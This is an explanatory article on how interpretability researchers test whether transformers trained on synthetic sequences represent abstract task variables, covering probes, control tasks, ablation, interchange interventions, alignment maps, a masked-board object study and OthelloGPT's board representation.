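# Abstract task variables in transformers trained on synthetic sequences, and the causal tests for them

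## Abstract task variables and the tests for them

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences of symbols, and nearly all current language models are transformers. It is usually trained only to predict symbols hidden from it. Good prediction may depend on information that no visible symbol gives directly, such as how many brackets are still open in a line of code, or which of two games a list of moves comes from. Interpretability researchers study whether a trained transformer computes this information, where it stores the result, and whether its predictions depend on that result.

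Natural text makes these questions hard to settle, because nobody knows all the causes of an ordinary sentence. Many researchers therefore train small transformers on synthetic sequences, which a program generates from rules the researchers wrote.

### How a transformer predicts

The network receives a sequence as tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. In a synthetic dataset, a token is often a single symbol, such as a bracket or a game move. In next-token prediction, the network receives the tokens up to some point and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In masked-token prediction, the training procedure hides tokens anywhere in the sequence, and the network predicts them from the context on both sides. Both methods are self-supervised, meaning that the right answers come from the data and nobody has to label it. Neither method gives the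 network the value of a hidden quantity.

The network turns each token into a vector of numbers, its activation, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets one position in the sequence collect information from other positions (only earlier ones, in next-token prediction), with weights that the network computes afresh for each input. A small feed-forward network, the MLP or multi-layer perceptron, then transforms each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the activation. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a paper on how language models encode causal direction, writes the work of layer ℓ as

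u = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = u + MLP(u)

where h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ. The activation is thus a running sum of whatever the layers have added so far, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns it into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores become probabilities. An experimenter can read the residual stream at any layer, or overwrite part of it and let the remaining layers run on from the edited value.

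### Variables that no token states

The data-generating process of a synthetic dataset is the set of rules that produced it. An abstract task variable is a quantity in that process that is not given by any single token and that takes the same value across inputs with different tokens. A surface feature is something readable directly from the input, such as the token at a given position, the length of the sequence, or how often a symbol occurs.

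Suppose every sequence consists of two letters followed by "yes" if the letters match and "no" if they differ. The inputs "K K" and "R R" have no token in common, but both have the value *same*. The input "K R" shares a token with each of them and has the value *different*. A network could get every answer right by memorizing the answer for each of the 676 letter pairs. It could also map "K K" and "R R" to a common internal state, from which later layers produce "yes" whatever the letters were. That state would be a functional abstraction, which is a representation that groups different inputs by their role in the task and that later computation uses according to that role. Both methods can give the right answers on pairs from the training data, so accuracy on those pairs doesn't show which one the network uses.

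Synthetic data help in two ways, both shown in the grid-world study *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024). The study used a transformer trained on short programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each training text contained the starting grid, the final grid and the commands, but never the grids in between. Because the researchers knew the rules, they could compute every missing grid exactly, which gave them the true value of the hidden variable for each input. Known rules also determine what would follow if the variable had another value. In the letter task, for example, changing the variable from *same* to *different* must change the answer from "yes" to "no". The strongest tests need to know what would follow from such a change, and natural text rarely provides that information.

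### The ladder of evidence

Claims that a network represents an abstract task variable rest on four kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on the network's activations, reads the variable.
2. The probe still reads it on inputs whose surface forms were absent from the probe's own training.
3. Ablation, the removal of a component or direction that carries the variable, harms the network's predictions.
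4. Changing the variable's value inside the network produces the specific output that the new value calls for.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

To train a probe, researchers freeze the network, run many inputs through it, and train a classifier to predict the true value of the variable from each activation. If the classifier does well on held-out activations, the variable is decodable. But because the probe was trained on the labels, the probe itself may have learned to compute the variable from whatever information the activations contain.

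Control tasks measure how well a probe can do by memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on real tags (97.3%) but much more accurate on random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5.

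However, selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. To memorise random tags, the probe has to identify each word, and some activations make that easier than others. Hewitt and Liang found their linear probe slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, yet more selective (31.4 against 26.0), and suggested that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the representation may contribute to the control score even when the labels are random. Its proposed probing method reached 74.48% on a control task of this kind, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

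A control task also has to target the surface feature that might explain the probe's accuracy, which in synthetic sequences is often position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models for internal states that lead to a correct answer when copied into another run, and it uses two controls for position. One gives all states at a position the same random label, so that a probe can succeed only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text outperformed the shuffled control, so they used more than position. Jin and Rinard train a second probe to recover the grids that *would* have occurred if the commands had meant something else, which is possible only because the rules are known. If these alternative grids are no harder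 to recover in general, a higher score for the true grids is hard to attribute to the probe.

Testing a probe on unseen surface forms also helps rule out memorisation. In the letter task, one could train the probe on pairs made from A to T and test it on pairs made from U to Z, where memorising the training letters would not help. A probe may generalise only partly. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets and probed them for depth, the number of brackets still open. On strings longer or deeper than those in training, the probe's estimates still rose and fell with the true depth, but the values themselves were inaccurate.

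Even a probe that passes all these tests can't show that the network uses the variable it carries. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a transformer on two arithmetic tasks whose inputs contained three numbers. On the first task, which ignored the third number, a linear probe found no trace of the remainder that only the second task needed, but a nonlinear probe recovered it reliably. Control tasks don't solve this problem, since the information may really be there. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, probed BERT, a transformer pretrained by masked-token prediction, for the logical relation between two phrases. The probes found it at nearly every location they tried, and correcting for selectivity did not change this result. In experiments that edited the activations,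 the relation affected the answer at only a few locations.

### What ablation can and cannot establish

The bracket transformers show how ablation is meant to separate the variables a model uses from unused ones. To predict a closing bracket, a model needs to know the stack top, which is the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. Sharma, Dawes and Raval found that attention in the second layer went almost entirely to that bracket. When they blocked this connection, accuracy on widely separated bracket pairs fell by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1. Blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by 0.014. The random block is a matched control, an edit of the same kind and size to a part of the network that should not carry the variable. Without it, a large drop might only mean that any damage to the network greatly reduces accuracy. Removing the directions that the probe used to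 decode depth had almost no effect.

The claim that the model uses the stack top is well supported, but it is less certain that the model ignores depth, because removing a probe's direction usually fails to remove the variable, as Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe*. Jiang deleted the direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on the edited activations, and the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. On bracket strings, the new probe read depth as well as before even though the deletion lowered the networks' task accuracy by nearly a third. A network can therefore still encode a variable after a large drop in task accuracy, and if accuracy doesn't drop at all, the network may still need the variable.

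Jiang's remedy is to remove directions until no linear probe does better than chance, and to compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting random subspaces of the same size. In two pretrained models, relative accuracy fell by 0.71 and 0.89, against less than 0.03 for the random deletions. Jiang acknowledges that the method still removes only what a linear probe can detect. For the bracket transformers, a near-zero drop in accuracy shows that the model performs almost as well without certain directions, but it doesn't show that depth plays no part. Sharma and colleagues also report that these directions help compute where attention goes.

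Even when the erasure is complete, the damage from ablation also shows only that later layers depend on something at that location, which may not be the variable in question. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision transformers that count objects, replacing the activations of certain middle-layer tokens flipped the predicted count, although probes could decode little about the count from those tokens.

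### Steering and interchange interventions

A more demanding test changes the variable's value and checks for one particular result. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the activation, such as the average activation for differing letters minus the average for matching letters. If the model's answer on matching pairs then changes from "yes" to "no", the vector has had the effect that the rules require. However, the experimenter chooses the vector's length, and a long vector may produce activations that no real input would. A vector of equal length in an unrelated direction serves as a control for this. The steering vector may also make "no" more likely directly, regardless of any comparison between letters. Checking for this requires tasks in which the same change in the variable should produce different outputs on different inputs.

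An interchange intervention takes its replacement value from another input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that this keeps the inserted values within the range that real inputs produce, and that the operation is also called activation patching or resampling ablation.

The test needs an explicit hypothesis, written as an algorithm A that contains the variable V, and a location L in the network N that is supposed to carry V. It also needs two inputs, a base b and a source s. Then:

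- A(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when V is forced to the value it has on s.
- N(b; L ← s) is the network's output on b when the contents of L are replaced with what L holds on s.

For a collection D of base–source pairs, the interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[ N(b; L ← s) = A(b; V ← s) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs in D and the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines it in the same way, as the proportion of pairs that agree.

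The 2021 paper on causal abstractions illustrates a causal test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to their sum. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), which sums to 15. In the hypothesized algorithm, replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If location L in the network holds the intermediate sum, copying its value from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12 too. Neither input normally produces 12, so that output is evidence that L holds the intermediate sum.

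A network can be right on every ordinary input and still fail an interchange intervention test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that computes "and" correctly on all four combinations of true and false. Its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%, because six of the 32 possible swaps (sixteen ordered pairs of inputs for each of two variables) give an output that differs from the algorithm's.

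### A worked example with two units

In the letter task, suppose that the activation at some layer has two units, h₁ and h₂. Both equal 1 when the letters match and 0 when they differ. The output layer is connected only to h₂, and answers "yes" if h₂ is 1 and "no" if it is 0. The hypothesised algorithm computes a variable V, which represents whether the letters match, and uses V to determine the answer.

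Probes on h₁ and h₂ each score 100%. If the base is "K K", with activation (1, 1), and the source is "R M", with activation (0, 0), the algorithm answers "no" when V is taken from the source.

| Edit to the base run | Activation | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy h₁ from the source | (0, 1) | yes | no |
| Copy h₂ from the source | (1, 0) | no | no |

The two probes were equally accurate, but only the second detected something the network uses. Swapping the second unit flips the output as predicted, while swapping the first has no effect.

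Under the accuracy formula, a unit can score well above 0% without affecting the output. Suppose D contains every ordered pair from a set of inputs in which half match and half differ. Swapping h₂ always agrees with the algorithm, so its accuracy is 100%. Swapping h₁ scores 50%, as would swapping any unit with no effect on the output, because base and source have the same value of V in half the pairs and the algorithm predicts no change for those. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues required their results to include pairs where the algorithm predicts a changed output. On those pairs alone, h₁ scores 0% and h₂ still scores 100%.

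The example also reproduces the difficulty with ablation that Jiang explains using much the same two-coordinate case. Setting h₂ to zero makes the network answer "no" to everything, but a new probe still reads V perfectly from h₁. Setting h₁ to zero leaves the answers unchanged, and a new probe reads V from h₂. Neither ablation removes V from the activation. The swap avoids this difficulty because its result does not depend on erasing V.

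### Alignment maps

Neural networks usually spread a variable over many units, and each unit helps represent several variables, so copying single units from one run to another mixes the variables up. An alignment map addresses this problem by changing coordinates before anything is copied. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an invertible function φ from activations to an equal number of new coordinates, some of which the hypothesis assigns to V. The interchange intervention applies φ to the base and source activations, copies the coordinates assigned to V from source to base, and applies the inverse of φ to turn the result back into ordinary activations. The network then continues running from those activations.

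Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network computes "and" of two truth values coded as 0 and 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when they sum to more than 1.8. The base input (false, true) gives units of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (true, true) gives 0.60 and 1.28. An algorithm that replaces the base's first truth value with the source's should output "true". Copying the first unit from the source into the base gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the network outputs "false" and the test fails. The test succeeds if the rotation is undone before copying, so that the coordinates are the original inputs, (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source.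 Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and rotating this again gives units of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

For larger networks, their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by keeping the network frozen and adjusting φ by gradient descent to make swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible. They tested it on a feed-forward network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The hypothesis that the network first computes "left pair equal" and "right pair equal" reached 100% agreement under the best settings, compared with 60% for the best match found by searching through groups of individual neurons. Those figures come from the same pairs used to fit the rotation, which somewhat inflates the agreement for any learned map.

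In a follow-up test of functional abstraction, the researchers tried to split the coordinates for "left pair equal" to isolate a part that held the identity of the first object. The result stayed at chance, about 50%, which suggests that the network had stored the relation without the objects. But in a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the coordinates that seemed to hold a relation between two words could be split almost perfectly into parts that held the individual words.

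Most studies restrict φ to rotations or other linear maps, because an unrestricted φ can align almost any network with any algorithm. Interchange interventions can also give misleading results for other reasons.

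## Hidden objects on masked boards

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, trained small transformers to fill in the hidden cells of a synthetic picture. Each picture contains one or more objects, and the abstract task variable is the object that a cell belongs to. The training data contain no object labels, and the network is trained only to predict tokens.

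### The boards and the network

A picture is a square board, 8 or 10 cells wide, with one token in every cell. The vocabulary has 21 tokens: ten for backgrounds, ten for objects, and an "unknown" token that marks a hidden cell. Before training, a program creates ten root objects, each a fixed 3-by-3 pattern of object tokens. It draws the tokens at random with replacement, and most tokens occur in several objects. The program then creates five composite objects, each made of four root objects in a 2-by-2 arrangement.

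To make a training example, the program fills the board with one background token, places one or more objects at random positions, and replaces some tokens with "unknown". The network predicts the original token in each hidden cell from the rest of the board.

The token in a hidden object cell depends on which object it is and where in the object the cell lies, and the board shows neither. A visible token only narrows down the possible objects. Even when its place within the object is known, it fits about two of the ten objects on average (the true one, plus a one-in-ten chance for each of the other nine). A network could combine several visible cells into an internal state that represents "object A" and work out the missing token from that. It could also rely on many separate associations between neighbouring tokens, without representing the object.

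The network has three blocks, each with an attention step and an MLP. Each attention step runs two attention calculations, called heads, side by side, and every activation has 64 units. Ferry and colleagues keep position in a separate vector P, which attention and the MLP read alongside the activations but never change. A standard transformer usually adds position information to the activations at the start, which mixes position and content in the residual stream. With P, the network never has to store a cell's board position in the residual stream, so the stream's contents are easier to interpret and edit.

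In the search for suitable settings, networks of this size correctly filled in every hidden cell on all held-out boards with one root object and on 91% of those with two. Both figures are medians over at least three training runs.

### Different tokens with similar activations

The researchers recorded activations at four stages in each block: attention's update, the residual stream after it is added, the MLP's update, and the residual stream at the end of the block.

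The learned input vectors of the ten background tokens were already similar before any block had processed them. This is possible because a background token is background on every board. An object token may belong to several objects, so its input vector can't identify the object, and the network has to get that information from other cells.

Ferry and colleagues compared two kinds of token pair: the same token in two different objects, whose activations start out identical, and two different tokens in one object, whose activations start out different. As the network processed the boards, activations in the first kind of pair diverged, while those in the second became more similar. The effect was strongest in the attention updates, which move information between cells. By the end of the last block, activations grouped by token again, which suits the task of predicting tokens.

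The comparison used only the ten units that carried the most information about the object, which favours the result. The activations still grouped by object with all 64 units, but the researchers describe the convergence as partial.

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) reports a similar change in transformers trained on a synthetic language whose sentences are generated from a hidden tree of symbols. During training, the activations came to reflect symbols high in the tree and depend less on the particular tokens those symbols produced.

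### Testing probes on new cells and new variants

Ferry and colleagues tested whether a linear probe for object identity would work on activations unlike those it was trained on. They trained the probe on the visible cells of 1,000 boards with a quarter of the tokens masked, then applied it to the hidden cells. Every hidden cell starts from the same "unknown" vector, so a probe that relied only on which tokens occur in which object would fail on these cells. Accuracy on hidden cells rose through the network and was perfect at the attention stages where the activations had converged. The network therefore seems to represent object identity in the same way for visible and hidden cells.

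A second test used a network trained on objects in which some cells could hold either of two tokens. This gave every object two variants, much as a face may have open or closed eyes. A probe trained on one variant identified the object perfectly from the other at the attention updates of the second and third blocks. However, the variants shared their remaining cells, and the network, unlike the probe, had been trained on both. The result therefore shows a common representation for two familiar variants of an object, but not that the network would recognise a new one.

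### Swapping object A for object B

To find out whether the network uses object identity, the researchers performed interchange interventions. Suppose the centre cell of object A holds token 14 and the centre cell of object B holds token 17. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Make two boards with the same layout, one showing A and the other showing B, and mask the centre cell of the object on both.
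2. Run the network on both boards and record the masked cell's activation at a chosen stage.
3. Train a linear probe to distinguish tokens of A from tokens of B, and rank the 64 units by the size of their weights in the probe.
4. Run the network on board A again, but replace the values of the top n units with those recorded from board B.
5. Let the network finish, and check how much probability it gives to token 17.
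6. Repeat with n randomly chosen units as the matched control.

If the selected units carry object identity, the network should answer 17 although the visible cells on the board still show object A.

In two cases the paper details, the researchers made the swap just after the last attention step. Swapping the 10 to 20 units the probe ranked highest was enough to make the network predict B's token, while random selections needed about 40 units on average. Random selections eventually work because cells exchange no information after the last attention step. The prediction for a cell then depends only on its own activation and position, so swapping all 64 units would produce B's token whatever the units represented. The evidence for an object representation is that selections based on the probe's ranking need fewer units than random ones. Ferry and colleagues summarise this advantage in a score,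 Δ, the area between the curves for ranked and random units as n increases.

A swap might also succeed because the activation from board B already contains the answer, token 17, and the swap simply copies it across. Two results count against this explanation. When the researchers ranked the units by how well they encoded token identity, the swaps had a much weaker effect at this stage. Swaps aimed at token identity became important only after the last MLP, when the network had nearly finished its prediction.

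The more direct control replaces the source activation with a prototype, the average activation over many tokens of object B. The prototype identifies the object as B but not any one cell of it. To answer 17, the network must combine "object B" from the prototype with "centre cell" from the part of the original activation that the swap left alone. Averaging may leave a trace of B's more frequent tokens, but such a trace couldn't select the right token for each cell. Ferry and colleagues report that prototype swaps were only slightly less effective than ordinary ones. The size of the reduction is hard to check because the paper's text and the caption of the relevant figure are inconsistent about which curves show the prototype swaps.

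### Swapping a single direction

A network may spread object identity over many units, so the researchers also built a new set of coordinates, called an alignment map, for each pair of objects A and B. They trained a classifier to separate A from B and took its weight vector as the first coordinate. They then removed that direction from the activations, trained another classifier on what remained, and repeated this until they had as many coordinates as units.

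Swapping one feature in these coordinates often gave B's token a probability of at least 0.5. Reaching that probability by swapping individual units took 18 swaps on average. The comparison includes only cases in which both methods succeeded in under 30 swaps, so it doesn't measure how often either method failed.

The result suggests that the network stores the distinction between two objects in very few dimensions. However, those dimensions came from a classifier, and editing along a direction chosen to separate two objects can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. The one-dimensional edits are also specific to a pair of objects, so telling all ten apart may take more dimensions.

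### Readable early but editable late

A probe could identify the object almost perfectly from a visible cell's activation after the first attention step. However, swaps in a single masked cell worked best in the last block, at the attention update and just after it. They had less effect at the end of that block, presumably because the network had already converted the object and the cell's position within it into a token.

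The weak effect of early swaps has two possible explanations. Early activations may contain object identity without the network using it. Or the network may use it, but editing one cell leaves the object's other eight cells unchanged, so later attention steps can recover "object A" from them. Ferry and colleagues call this self-healing. Other researchers call a network's compensation for internal damage self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

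To test whether the intact cells had been undoing the early swaps, the researchers edited every cell of the object at once. This made early swaps much more effective. Editing the extra cells after the last attention step brought no improvement, but the architecture guarantees this because cells can no longer influence one another. The evidence therefore comes from the earlier stages, where the results show that at least some of the early object information affects the prediction. The single-cell swaps had not revealed this.

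It is less clear that the network repairs anything. Even without an error-correcting mechanism, an attention step that pools information from all nine cells would outweigh one altered cell, and the experiment can't distinguish this from repair. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) gives some reason to think that the training data matter. A model trained on text from a synthetic hierarchical grammar compensated for damage even more than OLMo-1B, a language model trained on natural text. A model trained on data with only short-range word statistics did not compensate.

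### Object identity and relative position

The network also needs a cell's relative position, meaning its position within its object. The vector P gives the cell's position on the board, which doesn't determine its relative position because the object can be anywhere. Linear probes could read the relative position of hidden cells just after the second attention step and at nearly every later stage. Swapping in prototypes for another relative position changed the output most when done at the end of the second block or just after the last attention step.

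Just after the last attention step, the network therefore depends on both variables. Ferry and colleagues tested whether it represents them independently. They trained a probe for object identity on cells from eight of the nine relative positions and tested it on the ninth. It was perfectly accurate whichever position they left out. In the reverse test, they trained probes for relative position on nine objects. These were more than 80% accurate on the tenth, compared with about 11% for guessing.

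Independent representations would explain how a prototype can change the object while the original activation still supplies the cell's position. But the test only measures what probes can decode, and the researchers call it far from comprehensive. Keeping board position out of the residual stream may also have made the two variables easier to separate, and the paper doesn't include a standard transformer for comparison.

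### Composite objects

The results for composite objects show how much the training task affects what a network represents. When training masked only scattered cells, probes couldn't separate the composites linearly, and the networks couldn't reconstruct a root object that was completely hidden. Identifying the composite would have helped little in training, since the visible cells of a root object are usually enough to fill its gaps. When training sometimes masked an entire root object, the networks could infer the missing part only from the composite it belonged to. Probes then identified composites more accurately, and did best on the cells of the fully masked part.

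*Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. It shows that when a network reconstructs images with missing patches, the share of the image masked and the patch size determine which level of hidden variable the network recovers.

Ferry and colleagues then asked whether the network identifies a composite from its root objects or directly from tokens. They first looked for where composite identity affects the output. Suppose composite A consists of root objects a, b, c and d, with a fully masked, and composite B consists of e, f, g and h. Replacing "composite A" with "composite B" in the masked cells should make the network draw e where it would have drawn a. The swap had this effect at the attention update of the second block. At later stages, probes could still decode the composite, but swapping it had little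 or no effect.

They then edited the visible cells one stage earlier, in two ways:

- In the first edit, they changed the root object's identity along one direction and confirmed that a probe could still read the token. The composite largely disappeared from the next stage.
- In the second edit, they replaced every visible object cell with its root object's prototype, which removed most information about individual tokens. The composite remained readable. When they used prototypes of the wrong root objects, it did not.

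Both results held in the four training runs shown, and they support the view that the network builds composites out of root objects. They are weaker evidence than the swaps in one respect, because they measure a probe's output rather than the network's answer. The probe was trained only on unedited activations, so some of its failure after the first edit may be due to unfamiliar activations. The second edit makes this less of a concern, because the probe still worked after even larger changes when the root objects were right.

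The evidence for the opposite step, from the composite back to the missing root object, is less clear. In two of four runs, editing the composite disrupted the later representation of the root object more than editing the root object itself, and in the other two the effects were similar. Edits along random directions had almost no effect. However, it was hard to edit the composite without also disturbing the root object, so some of the disruption may have come directly from that.

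Ferry and colleagues compare the process to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short summary and then expands it again. On this account, attention gathers tokens into objects and, if necessary, objects into composites, and later steps turn these back into tokens. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, found a similar arrangement in transformers trained to predict the last token of sentences from a synthetic grammar. Early in training, these networks relied on the last few tokens and used only their first layers. Later in training, probes found the most abstract grammatical variables in the middle layers, while the second half of the network refined the prediction. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* reports that transformers trained to fill in masked tokens from tree-structured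 data can approximate the exact inference algorithm for those data. Both results make the general account more plausible, though neither replicates the board experiments.

### A network with a built-in code

Finding object identity in the ordinary network took many probes and edits. Ferry and colleagues also designed a network, the language-enhanced architecture, that must express a board's contents in a short code. In the first pass, an inference network reconstructs the masked board as before. In the second, another network converts the inference network's final activations into a "sentence" of 16 code words from a vocabulary of 128. In the third, the inference network receives a completely masked board and must reconstruct the original from the sentence alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction in the first and third passes and penalises sentences that use many words.

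The code words have no assigned meanings. After training, the researchers compared sentences for boards with the same background, object or object position, and found that in most cases one particular word appeared in all of them. For backgrounds and objects, that word also tended to be in the same place in the sentence.

The researchers tested the code by editing it. They took the difference between two sentences that described different backgrounds and applied it to a sentence about another board. Over 500 random edits to backgrounds, objects or positions, the network generally drew the board the edited sentence described. They also composed sentences for more than 4,000 boards by combining the average sentences for a background, an object and a position. Most of these produced the intended board, although about 15% of their words differed from the network's own.

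These edits are easier to interpret than those in the ordinary network because the sentence is the only source of information about the board in the third pass. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about the ordinary network. They show that a transformer forced to describe boards briefly develops a code organised around backgrounds, objects and positions. The ordinary network is not under that pressure and might organise its activations differently, so the evidence that it represents objects has to come from the swaps.

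### Limits of the evidence

The paper was posted as a preprint in December 2023, and as of January 2026 its arXiv listing showed a single version and no journal publication. No replication or direct criticism seems to have appeared. The paper describes four results without showing the data, including the claim that object representations develop even when training includes no composites, and the outcome of the two less favourable runs in the composite experiment. Ferry and colleagues note that their findings on composition contrast with those of Murty and colleagues (2022), who found little evidence of compositional structure in self-supervised transformers.

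The prototype swap is the strongest part of the case, and it is good evidence for a functional abstraction in the networks tested. It changes the network's answer to a specific token that depends on both the new object and the old position, and a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce that token. However, the edits used boards with one object, and the ten root objects never changed. The network therefore had to recognise one of ten familiar patterns, which is much easier than working out which parts of an unfamiliar scene belong together.

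That harder problem arises in real images, where results are mixed. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decide whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%. The best probe scored 90.2% on DINOv2, a model trained to give consistent representations to altered views of the same image. It scored only 76.3% on a masked autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct hidden patches, the task closest to filling in boards. Training a model to predict masked content therefore doesn't guarantee a strong representation of objects, at least not one that these probes can read.

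Even in the models with better scores, the representation is partly local. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that probes were less likely to assign two patches of one object to the same object the farther apart the patches were. The probes were also worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Every root object on the synthetic boards is three cells wide, so a network could do well on them even if its grouping worked only over short distances.

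## The board position in Othello-playing models

The hidden variable in the board game Othello changes with every move, unlike the fixed patterns on the masked boards. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, known as OthelloGPT, on lists of Othello moves and looked for a representation of the board inside it. Other researchers have since probed and edited the same network and trained versions of other sizes.

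### Why a list of moves is not a board

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour.

OthelloGPT is trained to predict the next move in a game, given only the squares played so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The input does not include the colours of the discs or show which discs flipped.

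For example, Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can reply with C4, which leaves D5 black, or with C6, which turns D5 white again because it lies between C6 and E4. After C6, Black can play D6, because the white disc on D5 lies between D6 and Black's disc on D4. After C4, D6 is illegal. In both games, the colour of D5 determines whether D6 is legal, but D5 cannot appear in the list of moves because the centre squares have no tokens.

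Whether a square is occupied is a surface feature, since the network only has to check whether the square's name has appeared in the move sequence. The colour of a disc is an abstract task variable, because it depends on the whole sequence and many different sequences give the same colour.

Li and colleagues trained their main network, which has eight layers, on 20 million games of random legal moves. On unseen games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, they trained another network without the quarter of possible games that open with C5, and its error rate was still 0.02%. A network trained on championship games, a much smaller dataset, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

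### Reading and editing the board

The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, while nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7%. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes' error rate never fell below 25.4%, so their success depended on something the network had learned.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe reported a different board. They started from the activation x at the latest move and repeatedly applied the update

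x ← x − α × ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the board the probe predicts, B′ is the target board, L measures the difference between the two, and α is the step size. B′ differs from the original board in one square. The probe stays fixed while the activation changes.

Editing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers still receive information about the original board. In one of the paper's examples, a disc's colour was changed at one layer but reverted at the next. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last, and the new colour persisted.

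After the moves C5 and C6, Black's legal moves are C7, D6, E3 and F4. If an edit turns D5 from white to black, the network should stop predicting D6 and start predicting B7 and F3. No legal game produces this edited board, since playing C6 always turns D5 white.

Half of the 2,000 test cases used such unreachable boards. For each case, the researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board, took the same number of top predictions from the network, and added up the wrong and missing moves. The unedited network, scored against the edited board, averaged 2.68 errors on reachable boards and 2.59 on unreachable ones. The edit reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06.

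That baseline is weaker than a matched control because it involves no edit. However, a random disturbance of the same size would be unlikely to produce the exact set of legal moves for another board. The unreachable boards are also evidence against the idea that the edit merely switches the network to a familiar sequence of moves, since no sequence leads to them.

The same edits can show which discs a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time and measured the effect on the probability of a chosen move. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, which makes sense if it had also learned something about good play.

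### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Their failure had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

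Coding discs as "mine" or "yours" suits the task because the rules are the same for both players. A move is legal if it traps "your" discs between two of "mine", whichever colour is moving. This coding also explains why linear probes failed on black and white. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is "mine" when c × t = +1. If a network stores c × t and t separately, recovering the colour requires multiplying them, since c = (c × t) × t. A nonlinear probe can learn this multiplication, but a linear probe can only add the stored values.

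With the new labels, linear probes were 90.9% accurate after the first layer and 99.6% accurate at the best layer. With black and white labels, linear probes reached only about 75%.

The linear representation also made editing much simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added a vector at each layer:

x′ = x + α × v

where v is the probe's direction for the desired state of that square (mine, yours or empty) and α sets the strength. This is steering, and it needs no repeated optimisation. It worked about as well as the gradient edit when changing a disc's colour, and better when removing a disc altogether. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, also rebuilt the linear probes and reports near-perfect results from edits along their directions.

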